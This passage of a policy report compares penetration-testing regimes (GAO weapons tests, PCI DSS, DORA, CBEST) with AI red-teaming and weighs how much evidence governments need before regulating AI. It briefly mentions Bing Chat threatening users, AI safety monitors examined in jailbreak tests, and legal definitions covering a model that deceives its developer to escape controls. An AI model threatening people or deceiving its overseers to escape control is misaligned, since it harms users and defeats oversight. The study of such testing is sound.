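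Money had been the main obstacle. In 2014 about 113 of Virginia's 133 localities used paperless machines that were more than a decade old. Cortes later testified that in 2015 the governor asked for $28 million to replace them, but the legislature refused and left local officials to pay. The state did withdraw one especially weak model that year.

Officials would have found it almost impossible to obtain a base rate for tampering, because paperless machines leave no independent record to compare with the count. Years without a known attack are therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked. Paper ballots make tampering easier to detect, so replacing the machines also gave the state a way to check its counts.

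### Weapon systems, 2018

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports of many tests that military teams ran on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with officials from nine programmes. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Some teams received information about a system's design, but they generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill.

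Nearly every programme tested had a flaw serious enough to endanger its mission. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Defenders often failed to notice the testers, including one team that was deliberately "noisy". One system detected the testers, but its warning light was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it.

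A Defense Department test official objected to treating the nine seconds it took to break a password as a measure of security, because an enemy with months or years to attack would hardly care if that took hours or days instead. The time an attack takes is therefore a better measure of security against amateurs than against states.

GAO made no recommendations, and the main decisions came before its report. In a law for the 2016 fiscal year, Congress had ordered the department to evaluate every weapon system by the end of 2019, and the department had issued or revised at least 15 policies since 2014. The GAO report cannot have caused those decisions, but the underlying tests may have influenced them, since the department's testers kept finding serious flaws. The report gave the public an account of results that had been scattered across classified or unpublished documents.

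Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the NSA replied that real enemies are not limited by a tester's deadlines or budget, and that extra information helps a small team imitate a stronger attacker in limited time. Testers also faced restrictions that an enemy would not. For example, one team was not allowed to attack a contractor's network.

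Other officials were confident in their systems without any test results, and pointed to lists of security measures they had installed. The tests were strong evidence against that kind of confidence, because teams routinely defeated measures that were on such lists but did not work well.

Congress ordered an evaluation of all weapons without needing to know how often enemies attack them. The share of tested systems that failed was useful, however, because flaws in nearly every tested programme suggest a problem with how the department buys weapons, whereas a flaw in one missile is a reason to repair that missile. Untested systems could still be better or worse than the tested ones. Choosing which weapons to repair first would also require estimates of who might attack each one and what damage they could do.

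### What made the findings persuasive

Five features could explain why officials took these findings seriously, but only one was fully present in every case.

| Feature | Eligible Receiver | California | Virginia | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Published methods | No | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Several systems failed alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
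| An alternative was available | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Possibility was enough to decide | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only for ordering evaluations |

The NSA and the teams that tested weapons were part of the Defense Department but independent of the people whose systems they attacked. That seems to have been enough for decisions inside the department. California was judging products that companies wanted to keep selling, so it had more reason to have a university do the testing.

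The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page lists the red-team reports, the test protocol and a statement on how the researchers protected sensitive details. The Eligible Receiver results were kept secret, and even the slides released much later, the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, are mostly blacked out. The slides show that the NSA soon gave the agency running the networks 80% of its list of vulnerabilities and planned to brief the defense secretary within a month. Officials who can see secret evidence do not need it published, but secrecy is a bigger problem when the people who must be persuaded are outside the government, as the critics of Eligible Receiver were.

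When all three of California's systems failed, officials could no longer blame one careless company or solve the problem by switching to a competitor. But similar failures do not show that a test was realistic. If laboratory conditions made one machine look weaker than it was, they probably did the same to the other two.

**Alternatives.** Most of Virginia's localities had already replaced their paperless machines by 2017, so the board knew the rest could too. California kept its machines under stricter rules, with elections due the next year. The Defense Department could seldom replace a weapon, and repairs were slow. One programme was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but testing a fix could take months. Another had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier test, and the next team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Its officials had identified a solution,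 so better evidence would not have helped much.

Proof that a break-in was possible was enough for officials to put someone in charge of network defence or withdraw a machine that left no paper record. It was less useful for finer distinctions, such as how leniently to treat Hart or which weapons to repair first.

These explanations are tentative because all four cases involve governments that acted. Other tests may have had all five features and changed nothing. Comparing the same government at different times helps a little. Virginia's legislature refused to pay for new machines in 2015, when researchers had already found many of the faults in the old ones. The Defense Department created its task force only after a real intrusion followed the exercise.

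Timing seems to have mattered as well. California's law gave Bowen until 3 August to decide, and Virginia had a posted password and an election two months away. These circumstances made it harder for officials to put off a decision.

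## What do regulators that require penetration tests do with the results?

Officials in California and Virginia had to work out what a break-in meant after the testers had finished. Banks and companies that handle payment cards, by contrast, commission penetration tests on a schedule, under rules that specify in advance what happens to the findings. Three such sets of rules use successful break-ins mainly to identify what the firm should repair, and none treats a test without findings as proof of security.

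### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers companies that handle card data. It is regulation only in a loose sense, because an industry body wrote it and card companies enforce it through contracts. Version 4.0.1 is current, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) v4.0.1* invited suggestions for the next version in June and July 2026.

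The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires a company to write down a testing method that covers its critical systems and the whole boundary around its card data. Testers must attack from inside and outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. They may be the company's own employees if they are qualified and organisationally independent. The company must then fix the exploitable flaws, in an order set by its own risk assessment, and repeat the test to check that the fixes worked.

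The findings stay largely private. An assessor who checks compliance reads them, and the company keeps them for at least a year, but the testing rule does not require the company to publish them or send them to a regulator. A flaw violates the rule only if the company leaves it uncorrected.

The Council says in its guidance that a penetration test has no "pass" or "fail", and that clean results are "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". That inference can be reasonable, but it depends on nearly all networks having flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of testers are competent and find something in 95% of networks, while the other 20% are careless and find something in half. About 71% of clean reports would then come from careless testers. If competent testers found something in only 60% of networks, that share would fall to 24%.

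The guidance also gives a company with a secure network no way to show that the network is secure. Herley makes the same complaint about security rules in general. And the guidance gives testers a reason to pad their reports with trivial findings.

The same standard does use pass and fail for a cheaper check. Young explains in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* that an approved vendor scans the company's internet-facing addresses, and the company passes only if it has fixed every flaw that scores 4.0 or more on a ten-point severity scale. Two vendors should get much the same result because a scan looks for known flaws from a list, whereas a penetration test depends far more on the tester's ideas.

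### Financial firms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most important financial firms to undergo "threat-led" penetration tests at least every three years, although the authority in charge can change the interval. The testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm and attack the live systems its business runs on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure.

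1. The authority notifies the firm. Within six months the firm submits a list of its critical functions, with its reasons for including or excluding each one, and the authority has to approve the scope.
2. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The firm picks at least three attack scenarios, of which no more than one may be speculative.
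3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would be unusually alert. Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the next stage.
4. The testers report within four weeks. The defenders write their own account of what they detected, and both sides replay the attack.
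5. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan gives the cause, the remedy, who is responsible for it and the risk of not carrying it out.
6. The authority issues an attestation.

A firm that uses all the time allowed will need about 14 months, even if the live attack lasts only the minimum and the authority approves every document immediately.

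The firm hires the testers, but the authority can block any who lack the required experience. Some firms may use their own staff with the authority's approval, as long as they hire outside testers for every third test. Banks that EU law classes as significant must always use outside testers.

The testers' report has to include the targets they failed to reach and the methods that did not work, which reports of jailbreaks usually leave out. It also has to list any help the testers were given (called "leg-ups"). Without that list, a reader could mistake an assisted break-in for one that an outsider achieved alone.

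The attestation lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test instead of ordering their own. It gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and the documents that the authority examined, but it need not mention any findings. It does not certify that the bank is secure, and a bank can receive one even after testers have captured every target. The authority can also refuse an attestation because the bank breached the confidentiality of the test, even if the testers captured no targets.

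### The Bank of England's tests

CBEST, the British scheme for large financial firms, began in 2014 and follows a similar sequence. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can ask for one itself. The regulator has more control over the scope than under DORA. It names the business services to test, the firm proposes the computer systems behind them, and the two agree on what the testers should try to do. The firm then hires testers from companies that the Bank has accredited.

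The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of cheating, whether by leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, warning its security staff, or pressing the testers for a favourable report. The firm must report to CREST, a membership body for security companies, any testers who manipulate the results.

The regulator receives the testers' report after the firm has removed personal information and technical details such as server names. The testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. This partly compensates for the test's deadline, which real attackers do not have. The Bank says the assessment is "not a pass/fail test". The regulator comments on the firm's repair plan and then tracks the repairs for six to 12 months, or longer if necessary.

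Unlike the other two schemes, CBEST also produces a regular public report on firms' common weaknesses, without naming the firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments, in which the Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The report does not give the number of tactics that failed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Its descriptions of what testers exploited are more useful, and include unpatched systems, passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets, and help desks that did little to verify callers' identities.

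The Bank warns that a quick repair often leaves the underlying weakness in place. For instance, a firm can delete the spreadsheet of passwords that the testers found, but its staff may create another.

| | PCI DSS | DORA | CBEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The company | The firm, but the authority can object | The firm, from accredited companies |
| Who sets the scope | The company, above a fixed minimum | The firm proposes and the authority approves | The regulator names the services and the firm proposes the systems |
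| Who sees the findings | The company and its assessor | The firm, the testers and the authorities | The firm, the testers and the regulator; the public sees common themes |
| What a bad result leads to | Correction and a retest | A repair plan that covers every finding | A repair plan that the regulator tracks |

### Repairs or certificates?

The rule texts mostly support the view that these schemes exist to direct repairs. A firm's duties after a test concern the flaws that the testers found, and no document certifies that the firm is safe. Directing repairs requires much less evidence than certification would. One successful break-in is enough to justify fixing the flaw it exploited, even if criminals were unlikely to find it, whereas a regulator certifying the firm as safe would have to know what the testers had missed.

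Completing the test and the repairs helps a company show that it complies with PCI DSS, and its customers may take compliance as a sign of safety. The Bank of England expects regulators to use CBEST results to form a view of a firm's security, so a bad result could have consequences beyond repairs.

Firms that expect bad findings to count against them have a reason to prefer a narrow scope and undemanding testers. The European Commission therefore encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same firm while the test is under way. But it also wants those officials to work closely with the firm's supervisors on interpreting the findings.

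### Thin evidence on testers and breaches

The regulators have published very little about how much two teams of testers would differ on the same network. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to hire a different company for each CBEST and promises extra scrutiny of those that do not. It evidently expects new testers to find new things, but it gives no measurements. In Erdem's experiment, one of the AI attackers took a different path in nearly every run against the same server, which is suggestive but poor evidence about human professionals.

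A regulator could measure the difference by having two teams test the same system separately. The overlap between their findings would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws neither team had found:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, including 4 that team A also found. Team B has found a third of the flaws team A found, so it has probably found about a third of all the flaws, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams have found 18, leaving about 12 undiscovered. The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

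The evidence that compulsory testing reduces breaches is just as weak. The PCI Security Standards Council asserts that fixing the flaws found in a test makes attackers much less likely to exploit them. That is almost true by definition, and an attacker may use a different flaw instead. The Bank of England considers CBEST highly effective, but its 2025 report does not compare breaches at tested and untested firms.

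The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) notes that CBEST reached its tenth anniversary in 2024, yet testers were still exploiting weak passwords in 2025. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as writing that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. These gaps may keep appearing because the tests do little good, because the reports cover different firms each year, or because the testers have improved.

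Comparing breach rates at tested and untested firms would be difficult. Regulators test the most important firms and some that have just had an incident, so tested firms could suffer more breaches than others even if the tests help. The samples would also be small. If one in ten untested firms had a serious breach each year and testing halved the risk, a one-year study would need about 435 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 13 assessments a year, CBEST would take more than 30 years to test that many.

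### What attackers exploit

Security officials can use records of real attacks as well as test results. Each publicly disclosed software flaw receives an identification number, called a CVE number. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, and ordered civilian federal agencies to repair them by set deadlines. The catalogue provides evidence of actual attacks, whereas a severity score estimates how much damage an attacker could do with a flaw.

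This helps because no organisation can repair everything at once. The number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams need data on exploitation to set their priorities. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, according to the security company VulnCheck, cited in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). For flaws that AI discovered, the share was about 1% in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

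The 1.4% figure is not the chance that criminals will use a flaw found in a penetration test. Testers report weaknesses they managed to exploit on one network, and these are likely to be more useful to an attacker than the average recorded flaw. Many of their findings, such as a spreadsheet of passwords, have no CVE number.

The share also depends on how people count. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 newly published flaws and 674 newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, but does not calculate a share from them. The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. The count of exploited flaws uses the date a catalogue first listed each flaw, not the date attackers began using it, so some of the 674 may be years old. The share can therefore fall because record-keeping has become more thorough, even if the number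 of attacks has not changed.

Catalogues of exploited flaws are also incomplete, so a flaw's absence from one is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days on decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, that VulnCheck had set up. The attackers exploited eight flaws, five of them within 24 hours of the CVE numbers being assigned. VulnCheck's own catalogue listed all eight, and CISA's listed none. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but anyone can check CISA's public list.

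Attackers also move much faster than testers. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). A firm that tests once a year has about a 2% chance of starting a test in the week after a given disclosure, and a firm that tests every three years has about a 0.6% chance. Penetration tests are therefore no substitute for prompt repairs, though they can show whether a firm makes them.

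The three testing schemes already use field data to some extent. The PCI Security Standards Council advises companies to choose which flaws to repair first based partly on how likely attackers are to exploit them. DORA and CBEST use intelligence about real attackers earlier, to choose the test scenarios.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Parts of these schemes would transfer easily to AI. A working jailbreak can justify a repair, just like a working break-in. A fixed list of prompts resembles a vulnerability scan, and a regulator could reasonably set a pass mark for it. A campaign by an expert is closer to a penetration test, so a clean result may depend as much on the expert as on the system. AI testers could also record failed attacks and leg-ups, as DORA requires. For example, the UK AI Security Institute read the safety monitor's reasoning during its tests of GPT-5.6, a leg-up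 that most criminals would lack.

Retesting after a repair takes longer with AI because models behave partly at random. Many attacks on ordinary software work every time under the same conditions, so a single failed attempt after a repair is good evidence that the repair worked. If a jailbreak used to succeed one time in ten, the tester would need to see it fail 29 times in a row to reject, at 95% confidence, the hypothesis that its success rate is unchanged.

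AI testers also have no complete specification of what the system should and should not do, so they often lack the clear end point of a network penetration test. For example, the same answer may be acceptable to give a nurse but dangerous to give someone else. Tests of AI agents are more like penetration tests because they can have a definite target, such as stealing a password.

A programmer can often fix a security flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. An AI model's behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers adjusted in training, and developers usually cannot find the ones behind a particular jailbreak and change only those. They can retrain the model or add a filter, but a reworded attack may still work, and the model may start refusing harmless requests. A developer would therefore struggle to write an honest repair plan of the kind that DORA requires, with a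 separate cause and remedy for each finding. A more realistic plan would address a whole class of attacks and state how much harder they should become to carry out.

A catalogue of exploited jailbreaks would need a rule for when two prompts count as the same flaw, as would a shared register of AI flaws. The catalogue would also miss most misuse of open-weight models that people run privately.

A break-in at one bank is mainly evidence about that bank, whereas a jailbreak for a popular AI model may work for millions of users and in every product that other companies have built on the model. The nearest precedent is cloud computing. Under PCI DSS, a provider that hosts many customers on shared systems must either give them evidence of penetration tests or let them run their own. One advantage of AI is that a developer can protect all of a model's users at once by repairing the model on its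 own servers. But only a few companies make the leading models, so it would be hard to keep them anonymous in a report like the Bank of England's.

Security holes in a bank and flaws in an AI model also put different people at risk. A bank that ignores a security hole may lose money and customers, which gives it a strong reason to act. If a chatbot helps someone plan a bombing, most victims will be neither the developer nor its customers. PCI DSS lets a company rank its flaws by its own assessment of risk. An AI developer with the same freedom might fix a jailbreak that embarrasses it before one that endangers strangers.

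Bank failures can also hurt outsiders, so when the regulator chooses which services to test under CBEST, its criteria include risks to the stability of the UK financial system. In an AI scheme modelled on CBEST, the regulator would name the harms that a test must cover and could also decide which findings the developer must address first.

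## How strong must the evidence be before a government acts?

The evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do and how harmful it would be to act needlessly or to fail to act when it should. If a regulator makes a bank repair a flaw that criminals would never have found, little is wasted. Blocking an AI model by mistake does more harm because it can deprive millions of people of a useful product, but allowing one by mistake could lead to deaths.

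The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on early evidence, they may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for better evidence, harm from AI may occur before they act.

### The case for a high standard

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful models guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and that the bill could harm American competitiveness. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements and argues against them.

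Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until researchers understand the "marginal risks" of AI compared with other computer systems. For deliberate misuse, that means first measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to the harm a person could already do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate.

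The critics are right that the numbers are poor. In the invented example of deaths from AI-assisted attacks, guesses that each looked reasonable gave totals that differed by a factor of a billion, so an official could use such guesses to defend almost any rule.

Bommasani and 16 colleagues took a narrower position in 2024 in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They asked for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal", which presumably means costly or hard to reverse. They also set four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a list of possible policies, and a plan for matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are too vague to tell when they have been reached, and that an existing database of AI risks arguably meets the first.

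In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues asked governments to state what they will count as credible evidence. A stated standard would make it harder for officials to demand more proof only when they dislike a finding. For adversarial tests, an agency could commit to relying on an attack success rate only if the number of campaigns is known and the judge's error rate has been measured.

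### The case for acting sooner

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with older ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, arguing against climate policy, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper's team print both beside a passage from Lofgren's letter, with the topics blacked out, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay regulation and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

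The parallels with tobacco and fossil fuels show that companies can use a call for evidence as a delaying tactic, but they are much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. An industry facing expensive rules would ask for more proof whether or not its products were harmful, so the request is almost no evidence of harm. The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels also turned out to be right, and a fair comparison would include warnings that turned out to be wrong. By 1965 there was already strong statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, while nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted mass killings.

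Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had unlisted company ties. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

The more persuasive part of their case is that evidence may never appear unless a government requires it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

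Waiting also works badly for rare disasters, because a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. By the formula for a clean result, nine successes show only that the failure rate is below 28%, at 95% confidence.

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, and are more like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence.

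They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union fully met nine, while the United States and Britain each met one, by having a government AI institute.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies, but most of the policies that Casper and colleagues want are not highly committal. The 2024 article also calls for a registry, red teaming and incident reports, although it does not say what regulators should do about them. The remaining dispute is over whether governments should make these measures compulsory and how much they would cost.

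Casper and colleagues call the risk of requiring a few companies to register unnecessarily "practically negligible". That seems right for registration, which is mostly paperwork. Annual audits and outside risk assessments cost more, which is easier to justify for a company that spends billions on AI than for a start-up. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these duties are too heavy by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. They also respond to the objection that disclosure leads to stricter rules later, saying this would happen only if policymakers found the disclosed facts persuasive.

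A process rule can also require tests that nobody yet knows how to do well. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concedes that people "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". It concludes that government should license private testing organisations to attract money and talent to the science of testing. That could work, but an official certificate based on a weak test might reassure people more than it should.

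### Weighing a missed danger against a needless delay

Kaur gives a rule for deciding when a clean result is good enough. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs *L* times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. The expected cost of release is the probability of danger multiplied by *L*, and the expected cost of delay is the probability of safety multiplied by 1. Release is the better choice when the first is no larger than the second, which means:

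odds of danger after the test ≤ 1/*L*

The odds after a test are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before it, *O*. So the clean result justifies release when:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × *O*)

If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, a clean result justifies going ahead without delay only when a dangerous model is at most one hundredth as likely to pass the test as a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less). If the test only just meets this standard, a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

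Few tests are that good. With a fixed list of prompts, Kaur's method requires 915 prompts if the dangerous model fails on 1% of them and 92,097 if it fails on 0.01%. Expert campaigns could be much faster. If they succeed 90% of the time against badly defended systems and 10% of the time against well-defended ones, as Kaur assumes for illustration, three independent campaigns that all fail would be enough.

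A clean result from a test as sensitive as the automated investigator in *AuditBench* would have a likelihood ratio of 0.63 at best. If the system were as likely to be dangerous as safe before the test, that result would justify release only if a missed danger were no more than 1.6 times as bad as a needless delay. With *L* at 100, a clean result would change the decision only if the probability of danger was between about 1.0% and 1.6% beforehand. At lower probabilities, release was already justified, and at higher ones the government should still refuse it.

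The same reasoning works in reverse for a finding that suggests danger. A measure is worth taking when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, so the finding needs a likelihood ratio of at least:

cost if the danger is not real / (net benefit if the danger is real × *O*)

In the next table, the costs and benefits are invented, in arbitrary units, and the odds of danger start at 1 to 100.

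| Measure | Net benefit if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of one developer | 500 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Duty to disclose test results | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Ban on the model | 800 | 400 | 50 |

The inspection would be worthwhile even after a reassuring result that cut the odds of danger to a fifth. The disclosure duty would be worthwhile only after a finding at least five times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. For the ban, the finding would have to be at least 50 times as probable.

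In this example, a universal jailbreak found by skilled testers has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it would not change which measures are justified. The inspection was justified already, and the other two measures still would not be.

A ban can meet the threshold and still be a worse option than an inspection. At a likelihood ratio of 50, the probability of danger is one in three, and a ban only just breaks even in expectation, while an inspection is worth about 166 units. If the government can choose only one of the two, the ban becomes better at a ratio of about 133. In practice, it can inspect first, which may produce the evidence needed for a ban.

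Nobody knows *L* or *O*, and the rule cannot settle disagreements about them. Someone who fears human extinction could set *L* so high that no test would ever justify release, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary could set *O* so low that no test would be necessary. But people can use the rule to work out what a decision assumes. An official who approves a model because of one clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.63 is assuming that *L* × *O* is below about 1.6, and others can ask whether that is plausible.

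*L* also depends on circumstances that a government can check. If criminals can get the same help from another model, blocking this one prevents less harm, so *L* is smaller. If a delay lasts only weeks, it does less damage, so *L* is larger. The rule also leaves out compromises such as a repair or limited access. In the Fable 5 case, the government first restricted the model and then restored access once Anthropic had added protection, which reduced the harm from both possible mistakes.

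### What a bad result leads to

Current rules mostly require developers to test models and report on them. The main proposals before the US Congress would also let the government stop a model.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What a bad test result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | The developer must assess and reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
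| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| US federal testing agreements | Voluntary | Nothing automatic |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in the House | The Commerce Department can suspend the model in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | The developer may not get approval to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

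Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. If the European Commission's own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU, the Act also lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce that risk or withdraw the model. The phrase sets a loose standard of evidence, since it does not specify how many successful attacks, or what kind, would substantiate a concern.

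California and New York require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get state approval before releasing a model. How a law defines an incident affects which evidence reaches officials. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The state laws' definition generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. The federal draft's definition did not require actual harm and left out deception.

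A bad result in the US government's voluntary testing programme triggers no legal duty, but the programme may be less voluntary in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a compulsory licence would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

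Several bills in Congress would mainly produce evidence. A House bill of 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme in 2025. One aim stated in their bill is to ensure that regulators decide "on the basis of empirical testing" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

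These are process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense, so by their reasoning the lack of good evidence is a reason to adopt such rules. The rules would be most useful if the reports included clean results and the number of attempts.

### Three bills that would let the government stop a model

The three main bills, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. MONITOR would require approval before a model's release. SAFE AI would place government testers inside AI companies to test models before the company or the public used them. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations for testing.

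The bills differ most in whether a model can be released when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the odds of danger are 1 to 20, a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, and the best available test has a likelihood ratio of 0.63 when it finds nothing. A clean result reduces the probability of danger to about 3%, but Kaur's rule allows release only at about 1% or less. A licensing body that followed the rule would refuse approval. Under a law that allows release unless the government objects, the same result could lead to the model's release, because officials would have to argue that a 3% chance of danger justifies stopping it.

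The July version of the FRONTIER bill put the burden of proof on the government (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. Trahan has since revised the bill, so some details may have changed.

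That version required more evidence for more serious restrictions. A provisional order needed only a preliminary finding, but it expired after 45 days. A final order needed a written finding that the risk existed, expired after 90 days, and required a new finding for renewal. This fits the decision rule. If missing a danger is 100 times as harmful as a 90-day delay, it is about 200 times as harmful as a 45-day delay, assuming that the harm from a delay is proportional to its length. A 45-day order would then be justified at half the odds of danger needed for a 90-day order.

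The bill was more precise about the size of the harm than about its probability. It defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk had to be "foreseeable" and "material", but the summary gives no minimum probability. An independent tester who concluded that a catastrophe was imminent had to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Two competent testers could disagree about whether the same results triggered that duty.

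The bill counted help with weapons only if the help was "not otherwise publicly available" and the weapons were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber. GAO's chatbot results would probably not have met this test, because the information was not new and one of the two scenarios was a bombing. The bill's definition requires something close to uplift, which GAO did not measure. The definition may be too narrow, because a chatbot can help a criminal by organising public information.

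The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their developers had to publish information about them and report incidents. Only developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending faced audits and independent verification. Casper and colleagues agree with critics that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can test models well. That argument supports the reporting duties better than it supports an order to stop a model. A threshold can show which models deserve a closer look, but a government needs evidence about the model itself before ordering a developer to stop it.

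SAFE AI would also let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Evidence for such a limit would have to come from capability tests repeated over time with the same methods. Jailbreaks would hardly help, because they test safeguards.

The three bills are at an early stage. The entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on LegiScan, a legislation tracker, shows that the original version went to House committees on 23 July with six sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill. SAFE AI, which has one Republican backer, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. By then, many of the test results that lawmakers are discussing now will be out of date.

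### The incident of July 2026

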